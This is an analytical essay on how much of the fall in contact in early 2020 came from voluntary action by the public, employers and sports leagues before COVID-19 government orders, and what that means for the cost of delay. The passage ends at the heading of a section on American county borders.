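# Voluntary distancing before government orders in early 2020, and how much of the cost of delay it leaves to governments

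## Exponential spread, delay, and what counts as voluntary

Voluntary distancing is a cut in contact between people that no law required at the time. It happened on a large scale in Europe and North America in February and March 2020, during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic there. People stopped going to restaurants, companies sent their staff home and universities emptied their campuses, in many places days before any government told them to. A stay-at-home order legally requires people to remain at home except for listed purposes. Americans often called it shelter-in-place and the British called it lockdown.

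Critics have accused several governments of causing deaths by acting too late. But if people had already given up most of their contacts voluntarily, an earlier order would have reduced contacts by less, and perhaps fewer of the deaths were due to the government's delay. Whether that follows depends on how epidemics grow and on what "voluntary" means, which varies from writer to writer.

### How fast infections grow

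The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London whose team modelled the epidemic for the British government, explained in his *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, how much transmission a population has to block to stop growth. It has to block half if R starts at 2 and three quarters if R starts at 4. His team later estimated that R in Britain in March 2020 was 2.8 to 3, so stopping growth required a cut of about two thirds, and a smaller cut would only have slowed the epidemic.

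R counts infections per infected person, not per day, so the speed of an epidemic also depends on how long one infection takes to lead to the next (about six or seven days for the original strain). For questions about delay, it is more useful to look at the growth factor, which is the ratio of one day's new infections or cases to the previous day's. A growth factor of g gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g days.

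Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, fitted three growth factors to confirmed cases in England. Cases first multiplied by about 1.21 a day, doubling every 3.6 days. Once the official advice of mid-March had time to show in the figures, the daily factor fell to 1.06, so cases grew much more slowly but still doubled about every 12 days. After the lockdown it fell to 0.96, and cases halved every 17 days.

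The *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) puts the British doubling time in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days. Both figures come from counts of newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals. The daily counts for 16 to 22 March give 3.7 days. The weekly totals rose 3.2 times, from 2,836 new patients in that week to 9,117 in the next, which gives 4.2 days. Patients entered hospital about nine days after infection on average, so the 3.7-day figure describes spread around 7 to 13 March, before the government advised the whole public to keep apart. The 4.2-day figure may already include some slowing from that advice.

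Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated a shorter doubling time of about three days, mostly from confirmed cases in European countries. Ferguson's objection to such estimates is that testing was expanding at the same time. British laboratories ran about 1,960 tests a day in the week of 2 March and 5,260 the week after, so some of the rise in confirmed cases came from increased testing. Pellis and colleagues could partly answer this, because hospital and intensive-care admissions in Italy grew about as fast as Italian cases did. For England, though, the hospital counts support Ferguson's range, and gaps in the earliest returns would, if anything, make growth look faster than it was.

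If daily infections double every four days, a week contains 7/4 = 1.75 doublings, and 2 to the power 1.75 is about 3.4. After a week of unchecked growth, 3.4 times as many people catch the virus each day as at the start, and after two weeks about 11 times as many. Ferguson's range of doubling times gives a weekly multiple between 3.2 and 3.7, and a three-day doubling time would give 5.

Deaths trail infections by a little over three weeks. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, drew together the published estimates: a median of about five days from infection to symptoms, and an average of 18 to 20 days from symptoms to death among those who died. The delay varies a lot between cases, so a sudden change in infections produces a gradual change in deaths. If infections double every four days, they double more than five times in three weeks,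 so nearly 40 times as many people are catching the virus on the day a person dies as on the day that person caught it.

Ferguson and his colleague John Edmunds used the same reasoning early in March to estimate how many cases the tests were missing. If one infected person in a hundred dies, each death implies about 100 infections some weeks earlier, and they assumed that infections had since grown tenfold. Their estimate was still far too low, because most early deaths from the virus had probably gone unrecognised. On 11 March the detailed list of English cases showed 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Ten days later English hospitals held 2,156 COVID-19 patients. Even if the number had doubled every three days, 16 would have become only 160, and Ferguson reckons that the real epidemic was about two weeks ahead of the data. Ministers, and people deciding whether to go out, were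 therefore relying on outdated information.

### What "a week earlier" means

A delay cost is the difference between the deaths that occurred and the deaths estimated if a specified measure had come a specified amount of time earlier. The estimate describes a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed as specified. Nobody can observe it, so a delay cost is only as definite as the description of what changes and what is held fixed, and "acting a week earlier" leaves most of that unspecified.

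Acting earlier might mean issuing the order earlier, with the public behaving exactly as it did until the order came. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* uses this meaning for its figure of about 23,000 fewer deaths in England had the lockdown begun a week sooner. Acting earlier might also mean giving advice earlier. In its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the Inquiry held that if the government had introduced its advisory restrictions before 16 March, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Ferguson argues more generally that early action can be somewhat milder than late action without leading to more deaths, so long as it brings R below 1.

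The third possibility is that everything happens earlier, including the public's fear, and the calculation by Arnold and colleagues comes close to this. They shifted both changes in English growth, the one after the advice and the one after the lockdown, seven days earlier. Seven fewer days of growth at a factor of 1.21 a day would make the epidemic 3.8 times smaller (1.21 to the power 7), a cut of 74 per cent. Their simulations gave the same cut in confirmed cases, and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. But Arnold and colleagues assumed that government measures had caused both changes. If fear or employers caused part of the first one, then saving some of those 34,000 lives would have required the public to take fright a week sooner, which no minister could simply have ordered.

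If only the second change is moved earlier, seven days of growth at a daily factor of 1.06 become seven days of decline at 0.96, and daily cases from then on are half their actual level. Arnold and colleagues did not run this version; it only reuses their growth factors. If both changes are moved, daily cases are a fifth of their actual level. The two calculations use the same data and the same number of days, but their results differ by a factor of two and a half.

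In *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021) changed even more at once, giving each country another's whole course of R from 13 March onwards. They caution that each swap exchanges public behaviour and government policy together. They also note that when infections double every three to four days, a three-day difference can double the deaths. Their method can show the effect of such a difference, but not how much of the difference was due to government policy and how much to public behaviour.

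### Four reasons why contact fell

Some people stayed at home because they feared catching the virus or passing it on, and this fear rose and fell with the news and local figures. *Pandemic responsiveness* (Besley and Dray, 2022) used data from about 20 million American smartphones and found that distancing rose with local cases and deaths even where no public measure restricted movement. The projections Ferguson's team gave the British government in March 2020 left out such reactions because no validated model of them existed.

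Organisations also made decisions for other people. When a company shuts its office or a university moves its teaching online, it acts voluntarily, but its employees or students have not made that choice and may not be frightened.

Another source is official advice, a government recommendation without legal penalty. The British advice of 16 March 2020 covered self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. The remaining source is legal orders, which include school and business closures and bans on gatherings as well as stay-at-home orders. Sweden never ordered its population to stay at home but banned gatherings of more than 50 people.

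Writers often divide the reasons people stayed home into the law and everything else, mostly for practical reasons. Orders have dates that anyone can look up, while nobody recorded the day a town became frightened, so a researcher can measure what changed when the law changed and call the rest voluntary. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson did roughly this when they compared visits to businesses in neighbouring American counties under different rules, and found that the orders accounted for the smaller part of the fall. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, attributes the larger part to consumers' fear of infection. That may well be mostly right, but a border comparison alone cannot establish it, because anything that is the same on both sides of a county line drops out. That includes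 fear, but also a large employer's decision to send everyone home and the president's advice on television.

The word "voluntary" causes the most confusion when it is applied to official advice. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* calls the measures of 16 March "voluntary steps". Arnold and colleagues also call them voluntary, but treat them as a government intervention whose date ministers chose. Both uses are defensible, since nobody had to obey the advice but the government had to issue it. The difference matters a lot for blame. Suppose half of a country's fall in contact came before any order. If private fear produced it, the government can argue that the public was protecting itself while ministers decided. If official advice produced it, it counts as the government's doing, and a government that gave its advice a week late is responsible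 for that week too. If employers produced it, we would need to know whether they were acting on official advice or ahead of it.

The four sources also overlap. Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, found that movement fell across the United States, in rural and urban counties alike, in the two weeks after California issued the first state order. The order may have alarmed people it did not bind, but, as they point out, the pandemic declaration, school closures and cancelled sports came in the same weeks, so the order may have contributed little to the fall. The Inquiry found that people in Britain confused advice with binding restrictions, so some of them probably followed the advice because they thought it was already binding.

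### Records and dates

Most of the evidence comes from records that companies collected for other purposes. Mobility data are counts of movement or visits, derived from mobile phone location records. Moreland and colleagues used the share of devices that spent the whole day within 150 metres of their usual night-time location, and Goolsbee and Syverson used visits to 2.25 million businesses. Card-spending records are totals of debit and credit card payments by day, place and type of seller. Both kinds of data are available quickly and cover very large numbers of records. But people leave phones at home or carry two, and neither kind includes how close people stood to each other or why a customer stayed away.

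Some of the dates below refer to government advice and others to legal orders, and the word "lockdown" doesn't reliably distinguish them. Ferguson notes that the Danish lockdown banned public gatherings of more than ten people and the first British one banned gatherings of more than two. Denmark, like Sweden, issued no general stay-at-home order.

| | January and February 2020 | 1–15 March | 16–31 March | Early April |
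|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 January: first confirmed case | 13 March: national emergency. 15 March: Puerto Rico issues the first territorial stay-at-home order | 16 March: federal advice against gatherings of more than ten. 17 March: San Francisco Bay Area orders begin. 19 March: California issues the first state order | Most states have stay-at-home orders |
| England | 31 January: first confirmed cases | 13 March: advice to isolate with symptoms takes effect | 16 March: advice to everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. 20 March: government tells pubs and restaurants to close. 23 March: schools close; prime minister announces the lockdown. 26 March: stay-at-home rules become law | Lockdown continues |
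| Sweden | 31 January: first confirmed case | 12 March: ban on gatherings of more than 500 | 16–17 March: advice to over-70s to limit contact, and to universities and upper secondary schools to teach remotely. 29 March: gathering limit falls to 50 | 1 April: ban on visits to care homes |
| Denmark | 27 February: first confirmed case | 11 March: prime minister announces closure of schools, universities and most public offices | 18 March: ban on gatherings of more than ten; restaurants close | 6 April: government announces a partial reopening from 15 April |

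Researchers have compared neighbouring American counties, Sweden with Denmark, and what happened in England in March 2020 with a hypothetical March in which the government acted earlier. In each case, they have to establish who reduced contact and what that implies about the deaths caused by official delay.

Even if voluntary distancing accounts for most of the fall in R, infections can still grow quickly while a government delays. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that R starts at 3, fear and office closures bring it down to 1.5, and a late order lowers it to 0.9. The order accounts for 0.6 of the total fall of 2.1, or less than 30 per cent. Without it, R stays at 1.5, and daily infections grow by about half every week that the government waits.

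## Employers, universities and sports leagues that acted before governments

In the first half of March 2020, before any American state or the British government ordered people to stay at home, several large organisations sent their staff home or cancelled events that drew crowds. Some acted within hours of new official advice, and others acted after an employee or player was infected. English football stopped the day after the prime minister told the country that banning events with crowds would do little to slow the virus.

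| Date (2020) | Decision | Government position that day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Microsoft and Amazon ask Seattle-area staff to work from home | County advice to do so, issued the same day; no order |
| 6 March | University of Washington ends in-person classes from 9 March | County advice to consider postponing gatherings; no recommendation to close schools |
| 10–13 March | Cheltenham Festival goes ahead | Mass events legal; guidance that they are safe |
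| 11 March | Liverpool play Atlético Madrid before a full crowd | The same |
| 11 March | National Basketball Association (NBA) suspends its season | Federal health official recommends against large crowds; no national rule |
| 13 March | English professional football stops | Mass events legal; government considering a ban |

### Seattle's large employers

On 3 March Amazon learned that an employee at its Seattle headquarters had the virus. The employee had gone home sick a week earlier. Amazon notified close contacts but, according to the television station KCEN, announced no closures or changes to its operations.

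The official advice changed the next day, when King County, which includes Seattle, had 31 confirmed cases and nine deaths, most of them linked to one nursing home. In *Local officials announce new recommendations to reduce risk of spread of COVID-19*, Public Health – Seattle & King County (2020) asked workplaces to let everyone who could work from home do so, but stressed that this was a recommendation, not a requirement. The department expected working from home to reduce workers' exposure to the virus and their absences through illness.

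Microsoft emailed its staff the same day, recommending that everyone who could do their job from home do so until 25 March to protect themselves and colleagues who had to come in. It described this advice as "consistent with King County guidance". Late that evening Amazon, which employed more than 50,000 people in the Seattle area, asked its staff to do the same until the end of the month. GeekWire's *Amazon changes coronavirus plan* reports that Amazon also based its decision on the county's guidance. Boeing followed on 5 March and cited the same health officials.

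Amazon knew on Tuesday that an employee was infected but didn't change its policy until Wednesday, within hours of the county issuing its advice. The advice therefore probably influenced the change more than the infection did. Microsoft had already sent people home when GeekWire reported its first two infected workers on 6 March. Facebook's case is less clear. The company closed its Seattle office after a contractor tested positive, according to Fox Business' *Facebook, Amazon each have a worker in Seattle with coronavirus*, but it told employees on Wednesday night, after the county had issued its advice.

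Officials may also have asked the companies directly to keep their staff at home. The journalist Charles Duhigg, interviewed in PBS's *Comparing the Pandemic Responses in New York and Seattle* (2020), said that the county's elected head, Dow Constantine, called Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to ask for this and made the same request to Amazon. If so, the Seattle closures were legally voluntary but began with a government request.

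Microsoft also gave the same recommendation to its staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, outside King County's authority, 13 days before the first stay-at-home orders there. On 11 March, a week after the companies acted, the authorities in Seattle banned events of more than 250 people, such as conferences, concerts and sports fixtures (King County, *Updated COVID-19 guidance for employees*, 2020).

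### Universities

The University of Washington, which had more than 57,000 students, announced on Friday 6 March that it would hold no in-person classes from Monday 9 March until the term ended on 20 March. Its statement, *To keep our community healthy*, referred to the spread of the virus in the region and to the university's consultations with public health officials.

The University of Washington's president, Ana Mari Cauce, said she decided to move classes online before she heard that a staff member had tested positive. KNKX's *UW shifts to online classes to protect students and staff* gives her reason, which was that students sat very close together in many classrooms. More than 26,000 people had also signed a petition asking her to close the campus. "I am not saying it is not safe to be in class," she said, as quoted in EdSurge's *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes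 Over Coronavirus Concerns* (2020).

The university applied the county's advice about crowds more strictly than the county did. Health officials were not recommending that schools close, and most school districts followed that guidance and stayed open despite pressure from parents. The university stopped holding lectures in person but kept its residence halls, dining halls and gyms open, so many students still ate and slept in the same buildings. Its sports fixtures also went ahead.

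Seattle University made a similar decision within hours, and Seattle Pacific University did so the same day, though neither had a confirmed case on campus. They may have been imitating the largest university nearby, since a smaller university probably finds it easier to close its classrooms once the largest has done so. The timing alone can't show this, because all three had the same county advice and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidance for universities that same Friday.

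The announcement also changed how some students saw the danger. Daniel Radu, a 21-year-old student, told KNKX that he hadn't thought the virus was "such a big deal" until the university's email arrived. If many students reacted as he did, institutional decisions like this one caused some of the private fear that researchers later tried to measure.

### Basketball and football

By the morning of 11 March the Ivy League, a group of eight private universities in the north-eastern United States, had cancelled its basketball tournaments. A congressman asked Anthony Fauci, the federal government's leading infectious disease specialist, whether the Ivy League was overreacting or the NBA underreacting. Fauci said he would recommend against large crowds, even if that meant games without spectators. Later that day most NBA team owners were leaning towards playing in empty arenas, according to an Associated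 Press report published by Fortune, *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020).

That evening a Utah Jazz player, whom news organisations identified as Rudy Gobert, tested positive. The result arrived while players were warming up for his team's game in Oklahoma City. The league called off the game and suspended the season the same night. Empty arenas would have protected spectators, but not the players, who are in close contact throughout a game. Mark Cuban, who owned the Dallas Mavericks, said in WABE's *NBA Suspends Season After Player Tests Positive For Coronavirus* that the news made him think about family and that "it's really not about basketball or money".

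Some spectators disagreed. A fan in Dallas said he had been in the arena for five hours and hadn't seen anybody with coronavirus. When the league called off another match just before it began, part of the crowd booed. These people had chosen to spend the evening among thousands of strangers, and the league's decision sent them home.

On 12 March, Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that ministers were considering a ban on major sporting fixtures, mainly because of the burden such events put on public services. He said the scientific advice was that a ban would have little effect on the spread. Late that evening the Premier League, the top division of English football, announced that all of the weekend's matches would go ahead. The league was already under growing pressure to stop, according to Eurosport's *Premier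 League, EFL and WSL suspended over coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

On 13 March the Premier League's clubs voted unanimously to suspend their matches, as theScore's *Premier League suspended until April 4 amid coronavirus outbreak* (2020) reports, and the rest of professional football in England stopped too. By then Arsenal's manager and a Chelsea player had tested positive, Everton's entire first-team squad was isolating after one player reported symptoms, and Leicester had three players isolating. The joint statement, The FA's *Professional football suspended in England until Friday 3 April at the earliest* (2020), attributes the decision "purely" to the number of people who had to isolate and the effect on facilities, and doesn't mention slowing the epidemic.

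Official advice contributed to that absence. From 13 March the government asked anyone with a new cough or a high temperature to stay at home for seven days. It did not yet ask the rest of their household to do the same, so Everton went well beyond the advice when it isolated a whole squad over one player.

Football also stopped before the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) recommended further social distancing "as soon as possible" on 16 March. On the day football stopped, SAGE was unanimous that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Both SAGE statements appear in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), a report by two committees of British MPs.

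### Events that went ahead

More than 250,000 people attended the Cheltenham Festival, a four-day horse racing meeting in south-west England that ended on the day football stopped. The organisers put in extra hand-washing stations and, according to the sports site The42, cited government guidance that major sporting events could safely proceed. On 11 March, the day the NBA shut down, Liverpool played Atlético Madrid in front of about 52,000 people, including 3,000 visiting supporters, according to Medical Xpress' *Liverpool-Atletico match linked to '41 additional' virus deaths* (2020).

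Edge Health, a company that analyses data for the National Health Service, estimated that the match was linked to 41 additional deaths and the festival to 37. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company compared deaths at hospitals near the match 25 to 35 days later with deaths at similar hospitals elsewhere. If one in a hundred infections is fatal, 41 deaths imply roughly 4,000 infections, including those later passed on by people who were at the match.

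The estimates are weak because similar hospitals may not have been at the same stage of the epidemic. An area only four days ahead would have about twice as many deaths at first, whether or not it hosted a football match. The British government raised a similar objection. The count may also be too low because it excludes spectators who fell ill after going home to other parts of the country or to Spain. Edge Health said that its findings could not establish causality.

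Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. The Covid-19 Symptom Study, a large British project, placed Liverpool and Cheltenham among the areas with the most suspected cases in the last week of March, at an estimated 5 to 6 per cent of people aged 20 to 69. Tim Spector, who led the project, said in Gulf Today's *Scientist slams decision to hold Reds match Cheltenham Festival* (2020) that the events had "caused increased suffering and death". But a high local rate can't show whether people caught the virus in the stands, in a pub afterwards or at work the following week. The festival's senior medical officer, Sue Smith, said that nobody could know where a particular person had caught it. In the BBC's *Coronavirus: Cheltenham Festival 'may have accelerated' spread*, Professor Kao suggested that genetic sequencing could help, since finding closely related viruses in people who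 had attended would make it more likely that they were infected there.

Even at face value, the two estimates add up to 78 deaths, while the UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000. The comparison is loose because Edge Health counted only some hospitals over a few days. Still, it suggests the advisers may have been right that banning mass events alone would have achieved little.

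The guidance probably did more harm by giving organisers a reason to carry on. On 16 March, Johnson extended his advice against social contact to mass gatherings and announced that emergency workers would no longer support them, though he still described the risk of transmission at such events as relatively low (*PM statement on coronavirus*, 2020). British racing stopped the next day. Official advice led companies in Seattle to close their offices within hours, while the Cheltenham festival stayed open partly because of official reassurance. A government that delays its advice can therefore delay voluntary action too, so what organisations did before an order was not always independent of what officials were telling them.

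### Why an employer's decision is not an individual choice

Microsoft only recommended working from home, so employees who were not frightened could still have come in, but they would have met few colleagues. It told staff in data centres and shops to plan on coming in as usual, however worried they were, although it offered to discuss leave or other arrangements with those at higher risk. Their job therefore determined how many people they met (later sections cover which jobs people could do from home).

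Microsoft's decision also reduced the number of people met by the staff who ran its cafés and drove its shuttle buses, who were employed by other firms. These hourly workers had far less to do once the offices emptied, but Microsoft promised to keep paying them. There were about 4,500 of them in the Seattle region.

Closing an office prevents all contact between staff there, including contact between those who would not have stayed away by choice. An office of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs. If half the staff stay away voluntarily, the remaining 500, who are likely to be the less cautious half, can still form about 125,000 pairs, a quarter of the original number.

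An employer also has a reason to act that a single employee lacks. An employee who comes to work with a slight cough may infect ten colleagues and lose nothing by it, a risk to others that economists call an infection externality. The employer would lose the work of all ten, so it has some interest in preventing infections between its staff, but much less in preventing infections among their families or other passengers on the bus. Legal liability could also give employers a reason to act, though Microsoft, the University of Washington and the FA did not mention it when they announced their decisions.

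The evidence on these cases does not measure how much contact the closures removed, separately from individual caution and legal orders. Duhigg repeats a Seattle resident's remark that 100,000 cars had disappeared from the roads one morning, but this was an impression, not a traffic count. He also contrasts Washington state, which had under 2 per cent of American COVID-19 deaths by the end of April, with New York, which had acted a few days later and had more than 30 per cent. He concedes that New York is also denser, relies more on public transport and may have been unlucky. A proper estimate would need to compare people in the same town, on the same days and in similar jobs, whose employers closed at different times.

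## News events and the fall in movement in mid-March 2020

Americans began to move around less in the second week of March 2020, about a week before California issued the first state stay-at-home order and about two weeks before half the population lived under one. Phone records establish this timing fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence of what started the fall, because the most likely causes came within days of one another.

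### When movement fell

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*, followed the daily movements of about 20 million Americans and compared them with movements in January. They counted people as staying at home if no trip took them more than a mile away. Travel held steady until the second week of March, but by the time the first state order took effect, the average number of trips per person had fallen by 15 per cent. In Washington DC, the share of residents staying at home rose from 27 to 54 per cent within two weeks in mid-March, before the city's stay-at-home order. In 8 of the 43 states with orders (counting Washington DC), the largest fall in movement came before the order.

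An earlier version of the study, *Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility* (2020), measures time from the date of each state's own stay-at-home order. Two weeks before the order, people in 21 of the 43 states were travelling over 10 per cent fewer miles than in January. One week before, this was true of all 43, and one week after the order the reduction exceeded 30 per cent in every state.

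Xiong and colleagues go too far in calling the fall before the orders "spontaneous". They left out county and city orders, such as those in the San Francisco Bay Area, and concede that this may exaggerate the spontaneous part. Other laws were also in force by then. Cronin and Evans (2020), in *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, found that public school closures affected counties with half the American population by 15 March and 99 per cent by 22 March. By 23 March more than 90 per cent of Americans lived under state bans on restaurant dining, entertainment and large gatherings. Someone under no stay-at-home order on 23 March may still have stayed at home because the law had closed the restaurant or their child's school.

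Cronin and Evans avoid much of this problem by looking for the day on which behaviour started to change. For every date from 15 February to 15 April, they fitted one curve to the daily phone data before it and another to the data after it, then kept the date at which the two curves differed most clearly. This turning point was 8 March for visits to entertainment venues, 10 March for the share of phones at home all day, 12 March for restaurant visits and 14 March for visits to grocers and other essential shops. In 45 states, the turning point for the share at home all day fell between 10 and 12 March. School closures affected only a tenth of the population on 12 March, so behaviour in most of the country started to change before laws could have had much effect.

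In a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study, Moreland and colleagues compared movement in the 28 days before and after each mandatory state order, and found that it fell in 97.6 per cent of the counties concerned. But California's order came on 19 March, and 19 of the 28 days before it fell before 10 March, when life was still nearly normal. A comparison like this would show a large fall even if the order had changed nothing. Moreland and colleagues claim only an association between the orders and the fall in movement.

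### The events of 11 March

On Wednesday 11 March the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The same day, President Trump announced restrictions on travel from 26 European countries, the actor Tom Hanks disclosed that he had the virus, and the NBA suspended its season. The top baseball and ice hockey leagues and the college basketball tournaments stopped the next day. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and 29 states announced school closures on 15 March alone. On 16 March the federal government advised against gatherings of more than ten people.

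A national graph of movement cannot separate the effects of these events. *Quantifying human mobility behaviour changes during the COVID-19 outbreak* (Pan, Darzi and colleagues, 2020) combined five measures of travel into a daily index and concluded that the national emergency "immediately triggered" the change it found on weekdays from 16 March. But 16 March was also the day of the federal advice and, for many families, the first Monday without school. Several of the same researchers worked on the study by Xiong and colleagues, which calls the mid-March fall spontaneous, a description that also fits the national graph.

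If Cronin and Evans are right that the national share of people staying at home began to rise on 10 March, neither the WHO's declaration nor the national emergency can have started the fall in movement, because both came later. The share began to rise in ten states on 10 March and in another 22 on 11 March, and the NBA did not suspend its season until that evening. Cronin and Evans's method could misdate a turning point by a day or two, so this evidence is not conclusive. It does suggest that the events of 11 March sped up a change that had already begun, with Italy's epidemic, the first American deaths and the first office closures already in the news.

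Only the Hanks announcement was studied with an experiment. Myrick and Willoughby (2022), in *A Mixed Methods Inquiry*, surveyed 682 people within 24 hours of his post. Of these, 587 had already heard the news, and about half of that group reported that it changed their attitudes and behaviour, according to Onmanorama (2021), an Indian news site. That is a large share for one actor's illness. But people are poor judges of why they changed, especially a day later and with so much else in the news, and nobody checked whether they went out less.

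The other 95 people had not heard the news, so Myrick and Willoughby could show the post to some of them at random. Seeing it affected how capable people felt of dealing with COVID-19. If the split was even, each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could have detected only fairly large effects. It also measured feelings and willingness to take precautions, not movement, and its participants were unusual because they had missed news that nearly everyone else had heard. The experiment supports the idea that a celebrity's illness can change how people think about a disease, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the fall in movement was due to the news about Hanks.

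### What a comparison between places can recover

Cases, deaths, emergency declarations and school closures reached different places on different days, so researchers can estimate their effects by comparing places. They usually use an event study, which tracks an outcome day by day before and after an event. Suppose visits to shops fall by 30 per cent in a county whose state has declared an emergency and by 25 per cent in a similar county whose state has not. Researchers would attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to the declaration and the other 25 points to the date, meaning everything that affected both counties at once. This method therefore can't separate the effects of the news about the WHO, the president, the NBA and Tom Hanks.

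In *Tracking Public and Private Responses to the COVID-19 Epidemic*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to several phone-based measures of movement. Announcements of a first case, emergency declarations and school closures each reduced movement by 1 to 5 per cent after five days. Gupta's conference draft (2020) gave wider ranges of 1 to 14 per cent after five days and 9 to 52 per cent after 20 days. The 20-day estimates are much harder to trust because most places had added several other restrictions by then.

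Gupta and colleagues also estimated the total contribution of state emergency declarations to the rise in time at home. The average rose from 9.1 hours a day at the start of March to 13.9 hours in mid-April. They estimate that it would have reached only 11.3 hours without the declarations, which therefore account for 2.6 of the 4.8 extra hours, or about 55 per cent. Cronin and Evans, who included six kinds of official measure in one model, attribute only 16 per cent of the rise in people staying home all day to emergency declarations.

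The two figures differ partly because they measure different things, since a person can spend several more hours at home and still go out. The more important reason is probably that school closures and other orders usually followed declarations within days or weeks, so an estimate of a declaration's effect will include theirs if the model does not separate them well. The lower figure is therefore a more believable estimate of the declaration's own effect.

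Lasry, Kidder and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of Community Mitigation and Changes in Reported COVID-19 and Community Mobility*, found that emergency declarations brought no sustained change in movement in Seattle, San Francisco, New York or New Orleans. Movement fell after combinations of measures, such as gathering limits and school closures, and after the federal advice of 16 March. It fell again after the stay-at-home orders. In late February, close to 80 per cent of phones in the four cities left home each day. By 1 April this had fallen to 52 per cent in Seattle, 47 per cent in San Francisco, 42 per cent in New York and 61 per cent in New Orleans.

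This doesn't necessarily contradict the event studies. A fall of a few per cent relative to other counties is easy to miss on a graph of one city. Timing may also have mattered in Seattle and San Francisco. Washington state declared an emergency on 29 February and California on 4 March, while 46 states, including New York and Louisiana, did so between 5 and 13 March. A governor who declares an emergency when the public is already worried may get a larger response than one who declares it ten days earlier. The average effect in the event studies comes mostly from declarations made between 5 and 13 March, when people were anxious, and may not apply to February.

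A county's first death had a stronger effect than any single policy on most of the outcomes that Cronin and Evans studied, and the effect grew over time. This effect is also hard to separate from that of the orders, because the average American's county recorded its first death only three days after its stay-at-home order. When Cronin and Evans left first cases and deaths out of the model, the apparent effect of the orders rose by 60 per cent on average.

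Local deaths cannot have started the national fall in movement. In 45 states the emergency declaration came before the first death, by an average of nine and a half days, and movement was already falling by then in most of the country. A shared national cause fits the timing better. *Fine scale human mobility changes within 26 US cities in 2020* also found similar timing across cities, and found that how much people moved in early April had little connection to local restrictions or local case rates.

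Comparisons between states can understate or overstate the effect of an emergency declaration. If news of one state's declaration frightened people in the next state, the difference between the two understates the effect. But governors probably declared emergencies where people were already growing worried, so some of the fall in movement attributed to a declaration may have been coming anyway. These errors are hard to correct because 46 declarations came within nine days, leaving only a few days' difference between most states.

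### Official signals inside the private share

Emergency declarations gave state governments extra powers and access to money but didn't restrict what people or businesses could do, so Cronin and Evans count the response to them as private. The table rearranges their results to show how much this choice matters. It compares movement about two weeks before each declaration with movement 25 days after it, and divides the change by cause.

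| Measure | Total change | Emergency declarations | Stay-at-home orders | Other legal orders | Everything else | Private share as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant visits | −65% | 9% | 7% | 12% | 72% | 81% |
| Visits to offices in business services | −60% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 66% | 78% |
| Visits to nonessential shops | −60% | 16% | 12% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| Visits to essential shops | −34% | 28% | 26% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
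| Share of phones at home all day | +17 points | 16% | 23% | 50% | 11% | 27% |

More than half of the "private" fall in visits to essential shops was a response to a governor's announcement. The "everything else" column also includes any response to the president's address and the federal advice of 16 March.

The private share also depends on how movement is measured. Private causes account for about four fifths of the fall in restaurant visits but only about a quarter of the rise in staying home all day. School closures account for 27 per cent of that rise, as much as all the private causes together. This is plausible, since pupils, parents and teachers can hardly stay home all day while schools are open. Many parents stayed home to look after their children, regardless of what they thought of the virus.

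Some voluntary distancing was a response to official acts, and the legal orders may also have worked partly as warnings. Cronin and Evans attribute about half of the fall in visits to essential shops to legal restrictions, even though the orders always allowed people to buy food and medicine. They suggest that people learned from the orders how serious the local danger was. If so, some of the response to the orders was voluntary.

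The effect of the declarations should be counted as the government's when assessing the cost of delay, because governors chose when to make them. People who stayed at home because of a declaration would probably have gone on shopping for longer if their governor had waited. It's much less certain that a declaration in February would have kept as many people at home, given what happened in Seattle.

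### How late the reaction came

The share of people at home all day began to rise on 10 March, seven weeks after the first confirmed American case and ten days after the first recorded death, on 29 February. The virus had been spreading undetected for part of those seven weeks. Deaths trail infections by a little over three weeks, so a person who died on 29 February had probably caught the virus in the first week of that month. If infections then doubled every four days, as they did in Britain in mid-March, they would have grown about 300-fold by 10 March. The true American figure could be much higher or lower, because the doubling time in February is uncertain and a few early chains of infection may have died out.

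A first local death had the strongest effect on behaviour of any local event, but it was also among the latest warnings people could get. In states that declared an emergency before their first death, the declaration came nine and a half days before it on average. At the same doubling time, infections multiply about fivefold over that period. People who waited for a death nearby before changing their habits were responding to an infection that had happened weeks before. A governor who looked at other states or at Italy could warn them sooner.

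## American county borders: how much the orders added

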